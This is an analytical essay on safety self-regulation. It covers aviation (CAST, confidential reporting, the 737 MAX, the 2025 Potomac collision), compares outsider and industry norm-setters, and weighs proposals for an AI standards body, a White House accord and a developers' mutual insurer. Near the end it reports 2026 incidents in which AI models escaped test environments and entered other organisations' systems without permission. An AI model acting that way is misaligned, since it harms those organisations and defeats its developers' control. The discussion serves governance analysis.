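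A permanent group of analysts compared projects from different teams by giving each past accident a severity score and estimating how much each project would have reduced that accident's risk. Suppose one crash killed everyone on board and another killed a quarter, for scores of 1 and 0.25. A training program that removed 60 percent of the first crash's risk and 20 percent of the second's would prevent 0.65 of a possible 1.25, or 52 percent.

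CAST also wanted a good return on its members' money, so it rejected proposals that would have cost a lot and added little safety. It estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and reduce the cost of accidents by more than $670 million a year. The plan was easier to agree on because it was expected to save the industry money overall. A precaution that protected the public at a net cost to airlines would be harder to agree on and might need a law.

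CAST's measures are voluntary, but the FAA expects airlines to assess the risks that CAST identifies, and an inspector may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't done so. The FAA can also ground an airline that is unwilling or unable to comply with the law. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no comparable authority checking what its members did.

CAST also revisits measures after airlines adopt them. Pilots reported that terrain alarms sometimes went off when there was no danger, and some pilots were starting to discount them. Analysts found what was triggering the false alarms, and CAST developed two measures to reduce them. Pilots then reported fewer false alarms.

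### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Studying crashes alone would not have revealed the false alarms. As crashes became rarer, CAST needed more information about accidents that almost happened. Airlines get some of it from flight recorders, which can show that a collision alarm sounded or that a plane came in too high. But a recording may not show why a pilot made a mistake, so the industry also asks people to report what happened.

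An airline employee can report a safety problem to a program that the company runs with the FAA. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, nobody can use it as the basis for discipline. This protection does not cover gross negligence, apparent crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsehoods. Air traffic controllers have a similar program.

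People can also report to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since setting it up with the FAA in 1976. NASA is a good neutral keeper of the reports because it neither employs nor licenses airline pilots. Its experts warn the relevant organizations of urgent hazards, remove details that could identify the people involved, and put the reports in a public database. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement.

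The case for leniency is that punishment can keep dangers hidden. The FAA (2016) worried that operators who feared punishment would cover up honest mistakes. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of a runway and reported it. The pilots said they could see only the taxiway lights, and a flooded electrical box turned out to have put out the runway lights. If they had kept quiet, another crew might have made the same mistake.

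CAST created the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system to combine such reports with flight recordings and radar data. By 2018 its participants accounted for 99 percent of US airline operations. Some people want AI companies to share incident data in a similar way.

Much of the pooled data is secret. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005), an FAA order, protected information about how airlines carry out CAST's measures from public disclosure. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes another FAA order, issued in October 2026, that protects certain information industry groups share. Aviation is still more open than INPO, because anyone can read NASA's anonymous reports and the NTSB publishes its investigations. But even the NTSB can request information from ASIAS only about specific accidents, and the ASIAS board must approve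 each request.

### How much of the improvement came from CAST?

Aviation Week's *U.S. Safety Incidents Trigger Broad Search Of Possible Factors* describes CAST as the "primary driver" of the lower fatality risk. The FAA is more cautious and also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The summary of the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 3* credits technology, operating practices, regulation and workforce professionalism for aviation's safety, without singling out CAST.

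Flying was becoming safer long before CAST. The trade publication AviTrader reports 26 deaths per 10 million passengers in the 1970s, 11 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 since 2000. It attributes these figures only to "research", so they are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, the biggest improvement came before CAST. But progress slowed in the 1990s, as Hart says, and sped up again after CAST began, as we would expect if CAST helped.

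The starting point also makes CAST look more effective than it should. Government and industry created it after what Matthews calls an "unusual series of major accidents", and a run of bad years is often followed by better ones without any intervention. Many of CAST's measures came too late to explain the early part of the decline. The team studying loss of control, another major cause of deaths, did not report until December 2000, and by October 2007 CAST had completed only 40 of its 65 projects.

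CAST's own figures suggest that other causes contributed to the decline. Its slides show the rate of fatal accidents falling by 82 percent between 1996 and 2007, but CAST projected that its plan would reduce fatality risk, a different measure, by only 74 percent, and not until 2020. Matthews reports a 73 percent reduction by 2007, but that figure, like the projection, came from the analysts' scoring of past accidents, so it can't independently confirm that the safety measures worked.

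The effects of regulation and CAST are hard to separate even for crashes into terrain, where the case for CAST is strongest. Terrain alarms directly address the cause of these crashes, but in 2000 the FAA issued a rule requiring airlines to install them. CAST may have helped choose the alarms and get them working properly, while the rule ensured that every airline adopted them.

Researchers might learn more by comparing airlines that adopted a measure early with those that adopted it late. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare, but near misses and false alarms might be common enough. The FAA's 2005 order makes such a study difficult for outsiders, because it keeps the public from seeing information about how airlines carried out the measures.

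### The 737 MAX

CAST's figures cover US airlines, so they do not include the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by Lion Air of Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people and exposed a weakness in how the FAA approves new designs.

The FAA has long let some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to examine everything and the manufacturer knows its own aircraft best. From 2009 Boeing could choose these employees itself. They represented the FAA when they approved Boeing's work, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

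The MAX had new software that could push its nose down if a sensor showed the plane pointing too steeply upward. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In October 2019 an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

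Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, and a regulator that did all the checking itself could still be misled. The FAA had also approved many safe aircraft with the help of manufacturers' employees. But the MAX shows that a regulator must keep enough expertise to notice when those employees are wrong or under pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for this work and set penalties for managers who interfere with it.

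Boeing is also a member of CAST, but its influence there is less dangerous because airlines, pilots' unions and its rival Airbus are members too. They have their own information and their own reasons to object to a bad proposal. When Boeing's employees approved parts of the MAX, few people outside the company knew enough to challenge them.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

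The FAA's helicopter route ran along the east bank of the Potomac, under the path of planes landing on one of the runways at Reagan National Airport (DCA). Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on its normal approach. The Army helicopter in the collision was flying above that limit, and it and a plane collided at about 278 feet.

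In its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB listed the location of the route first among the causes. It also blamed the FAA for failing to review the route and the available data regularly, and for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. The helicopter crew had twice told the controller they could see the plane, but they had not correctly identified it.

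The data showed the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the wider encounters may have been routine, with pilots keeping clear of one another by sight, which the data do not record. But pilots also reported about 18 close calls with helicopters a year.

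ASIAS supplied the 15,214 figure within weeks of the collision but had not been monitoring the underlying data. An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers in the agency's air traffic organization classified none of them as near midair collisions, because they focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule.

Others had only part of the information. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often its pilots flew too high. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

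Controllers at the airport had understood the problem for years. After a near miss in 2013, some of them formed a group that proposed moving or eliminating the part of the route next to the airport. Senior managers did not act, and members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

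Confidential reporting had partly worked. Controllers filed 520 reports about the airport through their program between 2011 and 2023, and they told investigators they were comfortable using it. But some air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. Promising not to punish people for their reports does little good if managers ignore the reports or punish people in other ways.

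CAST's methods also made this type of accident easy to overlook. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), a chart of fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft, has no category for midair collisions. CAST had worked on them, but only after it had dealt with the types of accident that killed more people. A ranking based on past deaths gives little weight to a disaster that has been narrowly avoided many times, so CAST needed the data on near misses.

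The failure was harder to correct because the FAA was both regulator and operator. When an airline neglects a risk, the FAA can step in, but here the FAA had designed the route and was running the control tower. Since 2004 a separate office has overseen air traffic control, but it is also part of the FAA. The NTSB could only make recommendations, and it found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by not carrying out some earlier ones.

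The FAA closed the dangerous section of the route in March 2025. The NTSB has since asked it to define when aircraft are too close, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in an encounter. A public database need not discourage pilots from reporting their mistakes, because it could use radar data without naming anyone. In January 2026 the FAA announced a single office for safety management, which five parts of the agency had handled separately. According to the Federal Register (2025), CAST now belongs to a larger US Aviation Safety Team alongside a group for helicopters. This could help with hazards that involve both airliners and helicopters.

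In November 2026, a National Academies review found persistent hazardous gaps near Reagan National Airport (Daleo, 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that one of them is an unresolved conflict over the altitude requirements for helicopter routes.

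## When do producers set better norms than outsiders?

The FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, but in most industries several parties have shared the work of writing a safety norm, checking compliance, paying for it all and punishing breaches:

| Norm | Who wrote it | Who checked | Who paid for the work | Who punished | Did the norm-setter make or run the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
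| Nuclear operators' standards (INPO) | INPO, with its members' help | INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants | Operators | Fellow chief executives, the insurer NEIL and the NRC | INPO did not, but its members did |
| Chemical companies' codes (Responsible Care) | The trade association | Each company at first, then outside auditors | Companies | The association, in theory | The association's members did |
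| Electrical product standards (UL) | UL's engineers | UL | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | Building inspectors, retailers and insurers | No |
| Federal car standards | NHTSA, partly from carmakers' own rules | Carmakers, with NHTSA testing a sample | Taxpayers and carmakers | NHTSA and the courts | No |
| Crash ratings (IIHS) | IIHS | IIHS | Auto insurers | Car buyers | No |
| Software disclosure deadlines | Researchers, CERT and Google's Project Zero | Researchers | Researchers, their employers and later software makers | Researchers, by publishing the flaw | Usually not, but Google did |
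| Airline safety measures (CAST) | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA | CAST's analysts and FAA inspectors | Industry and government | The FAA | Some members did |

### Does a norm-setter need to be a producer?

UL, NHTSA and IIHS set norms for products they had never made, and so did most of the researchers who gave software companies deadlines. So it is not generally true that only a producer knows enough to set a safety norm. The claim seems plausible partly because it conflates three possible needs: having people who have made or operated the technology, having access to the product, and being a producer.

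Outsiders can draw on producers' experience. INPO has never run a reactor, but it keeps up to date by borrowing engineers from nuclear plants to work for it. NHTSA based its first door lock standard on rules that carmakers' engineers had written. Some outsiders managed without much of this help. UL's engineers learned how products fail by burning and dropping them, and the L0pht's hackers took apart programs that other people had written.

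Access can be harder to arrange. IIHS buys its cars from dealers, so no carmaker can refuse a test. INPO's inspectors can watch a control room at work because the plant's owner belongs to INPO. The NRC runs no reactors, but its inspectors can enter the same plant because the law lets them in. A legal right of access helps little if the regulator can't use it, as with the 737 MAX's software. More engineers with time to ask questions might have solved the FAA's problem, and the FAA could have employed them without building airliners itself.

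Being a producer helps most with inventing precautions and showing that they are practical. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt. NHTSA had trouble requiring antilock brakes, which few vehicles had yet, but little trouble with electronic stability control, which carmakers were already installing. A careful producer can give a regulator the evidence it needs to require a precaution of the whole industry, but the regulator still has to act on it.

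Outsiders succeeded mostly with mass-produced goods that anyone could buy and that failed often enough for people to learn from the failures. These successes are poor evidence that an outsider could write a good norm for a technology it could not examine.

Producers with expertise have also set weak norms. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019) reviewed about 100 sources for the British government. One of its examples is the General Medical Council, which regulates Britain's doctors and which doctors help to run. Medicine is specialized enough to justify their involvement. But critics complained that the council could not ensure that doctors stayed competent after qualifying, and it did not require them to revalidate every five years until 2012. The review also cites studies from several countries in which food and alcohol companies wrote weak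 rules for their own marketing. These companies understood marketing well but had little reason to restrict it.

### Why an industry may refuse a worthwhile precaution

Suppose an industry has ten firms, and an accident at any one of them costs each of the ten $50 million in lost business. One firm could take a precaution that cuts its chance of an accident from 8 percent to 3 percent. The precaution is worth 5 percent of $50 million, or $2.5 million, to that firm. It is worth $25 million to the industry as a whole, because all ten firms benefit.

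If the precaution costs $10 million, no firm will take it alone. But if all ten take it, each spends $10 million and gains $25 million, most of it from the other firms' precautions. A self-policing body that got the firms to agree would leave each $15 million better off, and the public would be safer too.

The firms would still be tempted to cheat. Once the other nine have taken the precaution, a firm that secretly skips it saves $10 million and loses only $2.5 million. The body therefore needs a penalty of more than $7.5 million, or more than $15 million if it catches only half the cheats. Losing insurance could easily cost a nuclear operator that much, but losing membership in a trade association would probably cost a chemical company much less.

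Now suppose that an accident also costs the public $500 million. The total loss is then $1 billion, so the precaution is worth $50 million to society. At a price of $40 million, it is still worth more to society than it costs, but the industry will refuse it because the industry gains only $25 million, so only outsiders will demand it. Better engineers or stricter inspectors at the self-policing body would not change this.

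Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. A regulator that doesn't bear the cost might insist on a $60 million precaution that is worth only $50 million. Cheit found that public standards were sometimes excessive in this way.

The law can change the industry's incentives by making firms compensate the public. A firm that has an accident then loses $550 million, so the precaution is worth $27.5 million to that firm and $22.5 million to its nine rivals combined. Because the total gain of $50 million exceeds the precaution's $40 million cost, a self-policing body would have good reason to adopt it.

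This works only if the firm can pay. A firm with $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $10 million to it. The industry's total gain falls to $32.5 million, and it will refuse again. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and Trout describes this as the standard case for compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay the victims can charge the firm for its risk in advance, so the firm saves on premiums by taking care.

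The number of firms also matters. If only two firms shared the industry's $500 million loss equally, the precaution would be worth $12.5 million to the firm that took it, and that firm would spend $10 million on it without pressure from others. If 1,000 firms shared the loss equally, the precaution would be worth only $25,000 to that firm.

Real industries are more complicated than this example. The owners of Three Mile Island bore most of the losses from their accident, so a firm may have more reason to take care than the example assumes. In a competitive industry, rivals may pick up the customers of a firm that has an accident, which gives them less reason to police that firm. Nobody knows the true probability of a rare disaster, and a firm that underestimates it may refuse even a precaution that would pay for itself.

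### When self-policing works

*Industry self-regulation* (1997), by Gunningham and INPO's historian, Rees, argues that economists had largely ignored self-policing because they study individuals more than groups, and that scholars of regulation had dismissed it too soon. The paper also examines "industrial morality", roughly a shared sense of how a responsible company in the industry behaves. The ten firms in the example lack this sense and do only what is profitable. A utility executive who is ashamed to see his plant ranked last may fix its problems without calculating the financial return.

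Shame does not move everyone. Gunningham and Rees also consider pressure from outside the industry and the roles of the state and third parties, and they claim only that self-regulation can work in some contexts. Gunningham had earlier studied Responsible Care for the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, which describes a classic remedy for free-riding as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on". Most firms follow the code willingly, but they may stop unless somebody forces the rest to follow it too.

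McEntaggart and colleagues found that peer pressure is most likely to get firms to join a program when their industry is small and its members are similar and closely connected. The threat of a new law can push firms to start policing themselves or to do it better, but monitoring them without an explicit threat may improve results more. Much of this evidence comes from firms' own accounts of their motives, which may be inaccurate, and only one of the reviewed studies was an experiment.

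The review also partly defends lenient codes, because they attract more members. If the firms are alike, a code that cuts accidents by 10 percent at 100 firms prevents twice as many accidents as one that halves them at ten. But a lenient code still has to achieve something, and Responsible Care's pollution code apparently did not.

Most of this research concerns groups of firms. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explicitly distinguishes an industry's self-regulation from the actions of a single firm. This research therefore gives little support to hopes of a race to the top.

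*Self-Regulation Versus Command and Control?* (1997) concludes that a combination of self-policing and government regulation is best in the vast majority of circumstances. INPO and CAST both fit this view, since each relied on a regulator that could close a plant or ground an airline. But nearly every hazardous industry already has some of each, so it is hard to find cases that could prove the claim wrong.

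### Can insurers act as regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers collect detailed accident data and lose money if they misjudge a risk, whereas a government agency does not pay for the harm it fails to prevent.

Insurers have a financial reason to want fewer accidents, as Ben-Shahar and Logue explain in a shorter version of the article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on claims. An insurer that knows a cheap way to reduce a risk can also require policyholders to use it, lower its prices and win customers from its rivals.

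Insurers may even pay for benefits that their customers ignore. Lojack, a transmitter that helps people recover stolen cars, deters thieves in general, so it also protects cars that don't have it. Few drivers will pay to protect other people's cars, but an insurer that covers many of those cars has a reason to. Insurers often give a 20 percent discount to drivers who install the device.

Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, think these hopes are exaggerated. They argue that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. Suppose a group of factories would have 10 fires a year without insurance. Insurance makes the owners careless, which raises the number to 15, and the insurer's inspections bring it down to 11. The inspections prevent four fires a year, but the factories still have one more than they would without insurance. Competition can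 also discourage insurers from trying harder. According to Trout, Abraham and Schwarcz point out that an insurer may spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer to a rival with a lower price.

Trout tries to work out when each side is right. He considers how far firms' existing incentives fall short, which determines how much good an insurer could do, and how much effort the insurer is likely to make. Insurers have the most room to help with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Someone worried about a dangerous power tool can buy a different brand, but a family living next to a chemical plant can't protect itself that way. Studies of pollution insurance broadly support Trout's view. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has at best helped a little and has sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against disasters such as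 oil spills seems to have reduced them.

Insurers work harder when they have more to lose. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He also found that specialized insurers do better than general ones, and that nearly all the best-known successes involved mutuals, which their customers own.

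The ten-firm example suggests one reason the mutuals succeeded. If an outside insurer covers the public's $500 million loss, the precaution saves that insurer $25 million and the firm another $2.5 million, so together they would not pay $40 million for it. A mutual owned by all ten firms would also count the damage to the other nine, which raises the value of the precaution to $50 million. But a mutual is a group of producers acting through their own insurer, so its success is good evidence that producers can police themselves when their own money is at stake, and weaker evidence that outside insurers can regulate an industry.

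Liability insurers can also save money without making anyone safer, because they pay less when victims can't prove their case. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have helped clients by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. He favors strict liability, which makes a firm pay for an accident even if the firm wasn't careless, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

Insurance against a customer's own losses has a different weakness, as Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge, because the insurer doesn't pay for harm to others. An insurer that covers only a driver's own injuries has reason to favor a large, heavy car, even though such a car endangers people in other cars. If the insurer also covers injuries the driver causes to others, it has to take that danger into account.

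*The Dark Side of Insurance* raises the possibility that insurers gain from prolonging a risk. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, they help fund more attacks, which increase demand for cyber insurance. Trout notes that other scholars dispute whether insurers increase risks deliberately. Insurers can also refuse to cover a danger. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, calls this "regulating by withdrawal" in the case of AI.

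### Conditions for each arrangement

Producers are most likely to police themselves well under these conditions:

- One firm's accident costs the others a great deal.
- The firms are few, and similar enough to judge one another's work.
- A regulator or insurer can impose a penalty larger than what a firm saves by cheating.

Different conditions favor outsiders:

- They can buy and test the product without the producer's permission, or the law gives them equivalent access.
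- The harm is frequent and measurable enough to distinguish safer products from more dangerous ones.
- Insurers or others who bear the losses pay for the work and cannot easily stop covering the risk.

A joint arrangement suits hazards that the industry's workers notice first and might hide if they feared punishment. The regulator must be lenient about honest mistakes but still able to stop a firm that breaks the law. Joint bodies agree most easily on measures that save the industry money overall, as CAST's plan did. They are unlikely to adopt the $40 million precaution unless the government insists.

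These conditions come from a handful of industries, so using the same industries to prove them would be circular. Cases that do not fit the conditions are more informative.

### Cases that do not fit

Responsible Care's members shared a fate and faced a threat of new laws, but they did no better on pollution than other companies, perhaps because the program lacked penalties and had too many dissimilar members. It did seem to protect members' share prices from one another's accidents. In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King calls the program a financial success and worries that such programs "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". Shared fate gives firms a reason to improve either their industry's safety or its reputation, and improving the reputation may be cheaper.

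American nuclear operators met most of the conditions for self-policing long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they did not create a body to inspect one another's plants until after it. Favorable conditions may therefore exist for years before anyone acts on them.

UL does not fit the condition about who pays. Its label became more powerful after manufacturers took over most of the cost from insurers. An outsider can apparently take producers' money and remain fairly strict if the producers can't easily go elsewhere.

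Google's Project Zero is harder to classify because Google makes software itself. But like an independent researcher, the team can examine a program or publish a flaw without another company's agreement, so its power over vendors doesn't depend on Google being a producer.

By 1955, cars met most of the conditions that favor outsiders, and insurers were already paying many of the claims. But Congress did not act until after the scandal over GM's detectives in 1966, and IIHS's first crash ratings came almost three decades after that.

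## Could AI companies police one another?

Producers police one another best when there are few of them, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that leaders of most of these companies sat around one table at the White House on September 29, 2026. The companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a researcher at one could probably judge another company's work.

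AI companies also employ much of the necessary expertise. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that few people can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that these people increasingly work in the private sector. INPO dealt with a similar shortage by borrowing engineers from nuclear plants. AI companies could also lend researchers to a shared body, but they have more secrets to protect than utilities did. Utilities barely competed with one another for much of INPO's history, whereas a Google researcher who inspected OpenAI could take knowledge of its training methods back to Google.

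Expertise inside a company also does little good if its managers ignore it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Inspectors from other companies could have taken the same warnings to OpenAI's board, as INPO does when a utility won't cooperate. But Simpson, Ortega and Trager draw lessons for AI from nuclear and aviation bodies that were backed by regulators who could stop a company from operating.

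### Would one company's disaster hurt the others?

If frontier developers share a reputation, as Trout suggests, an accident at one should hurt the others. The incidents of 2026 were a mild test of this. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

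The public was worried about the whole industry. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But investors were still eager: that month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. The AI incidents were far less serious than a meltdown, so this eagerness is weak evidence about how investors would react to a disaster.

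Shared fate gives AI companies less reason to police one another than it gave nuclear utilities, because AI companies compete for customers. Suppose a disaster at one developer leads to new rules that cost each rival $10 billion. A rival that also gains $4 billion in business from the developer's former customers still loses $6 billion, so it has good reason to prevent the disaster. If it gains $12 billion in business, it ends up $2 billion better off. The utilities had little such incentive in 1979, because households could not switch to another company's reactor. Whether AI companies would gain or lose from a rival's disaster depends largely on whether customers and governments would blame the company or the technology.

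A developer that spends an extra month testing a model may lose sales to its rivals. If they all spend the extra month, those losses largely cancel out, so a joint rule costs each company less than taking the extra month alone. But the rule makes cheating more attractive, so the companies would need a way to detect and punish it.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to a Standards Authority

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does the part of INPO's work that companies find easiest to accept, but does not inspect or punish its members.

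On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further and proposed a US-led standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokers. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to sell a model in the United States.

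Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

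Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15 and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By September 24 the companies planned to start the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

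The Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should keep the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources for all the work.

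The group's possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organization METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's center. Both used to do research at OpenAI, so they know how developers work, and neither is now employed by one. But Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would make it harder for him to judge OpenAI impartially. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

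### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds, writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can punish brokers itself. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry representatives. Despite these safeguards, neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008, even though his brokerage was a FINRA member.

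Like FINRA, the planned Standards Authority would be a private body that writes standards for its industry. But reports of the plan describe few of the features that give FINRA its power:

| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, with few exceptions | No, but every nuclear operator has | Undecided |
| Who runs it? | A board on which public members outnumber the industry's | Its chief executive and executives of member companies | Undecided |
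| Does it examine members? | Yes | Yes, about every two years | Undecided |
| What can a company lose? | The right to do business | Its insurance and its standing among its peers | Not set out |
| Which public authority stands behind it? | The SEC | The NRC | None |

Stan (2026) confirms in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports set out no enforcement powers. INPO also lacks compulsory membership and a government supervisor, but its members' insurer and the NRC make up for much of this. No federal agency has a power over AI models comparable to the NRC's power to close a reactor. Unless that changes, the Standards Authority would at first resemble Responsible Care more than either of the better-known bodies it is modeled on.

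Hassabis's proposal was closer to FINRA, because taking part would eventually have become compulsory. But testing in the 30 days before release would come too late for some dangers. Several of the models that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them. A body meant to prevent such incidents would need rules for how companies run their tests, and inspectors who could visit companies to check that they comply.

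### The White House accord

Six companies made a separate set of promises on September 29, when their leaders signed an agreement with President Trump. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The two names almost certainly refer to one document, because the date, signatories and terms all match. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed as SpaceX in December.

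Each company promised to control its models during training and deployment, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team is to make sure these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

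On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

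The accord is broader than the Standards Authority in one respect, since Meta and Nvidia signed it after their chief executives had opposed a regulator. But it is weaker than it sounds because, like Responsible Care, it sets out management practices for companies to adopt without requiring any particular result. A company could have a team, an auditor and a committee and still set itself very low standards. The companies will also choose their auditors before the Standards Authority can accredit any, unless it launches sooner than planned.

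Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Some government pressure may follow. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and in October a White House task force began a 120-day study of how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On schedule, the study would finish in mid-February 2027.

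### An insurer that the developers own

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer that would give developers a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Neither of the other two plans does this. They think the courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI's risks, and that most lawsuits are settled by lawyers without experts finding out what went wrong. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research.

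Suppose five developers own a mutual insurer equally, and it pays $50 billion to the victims of an accident at one of them. Each developer loses $10 billion, even if the public blames only the one that had the accident, so they all have a strong reason to inspect one another beforehand. The insurer could also charge a careless member more or refuse to cover it.

All three proponents work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could gain if policymakers turn to insurance. Trout notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research behind that earlier article before joining the company, which did not fund it.

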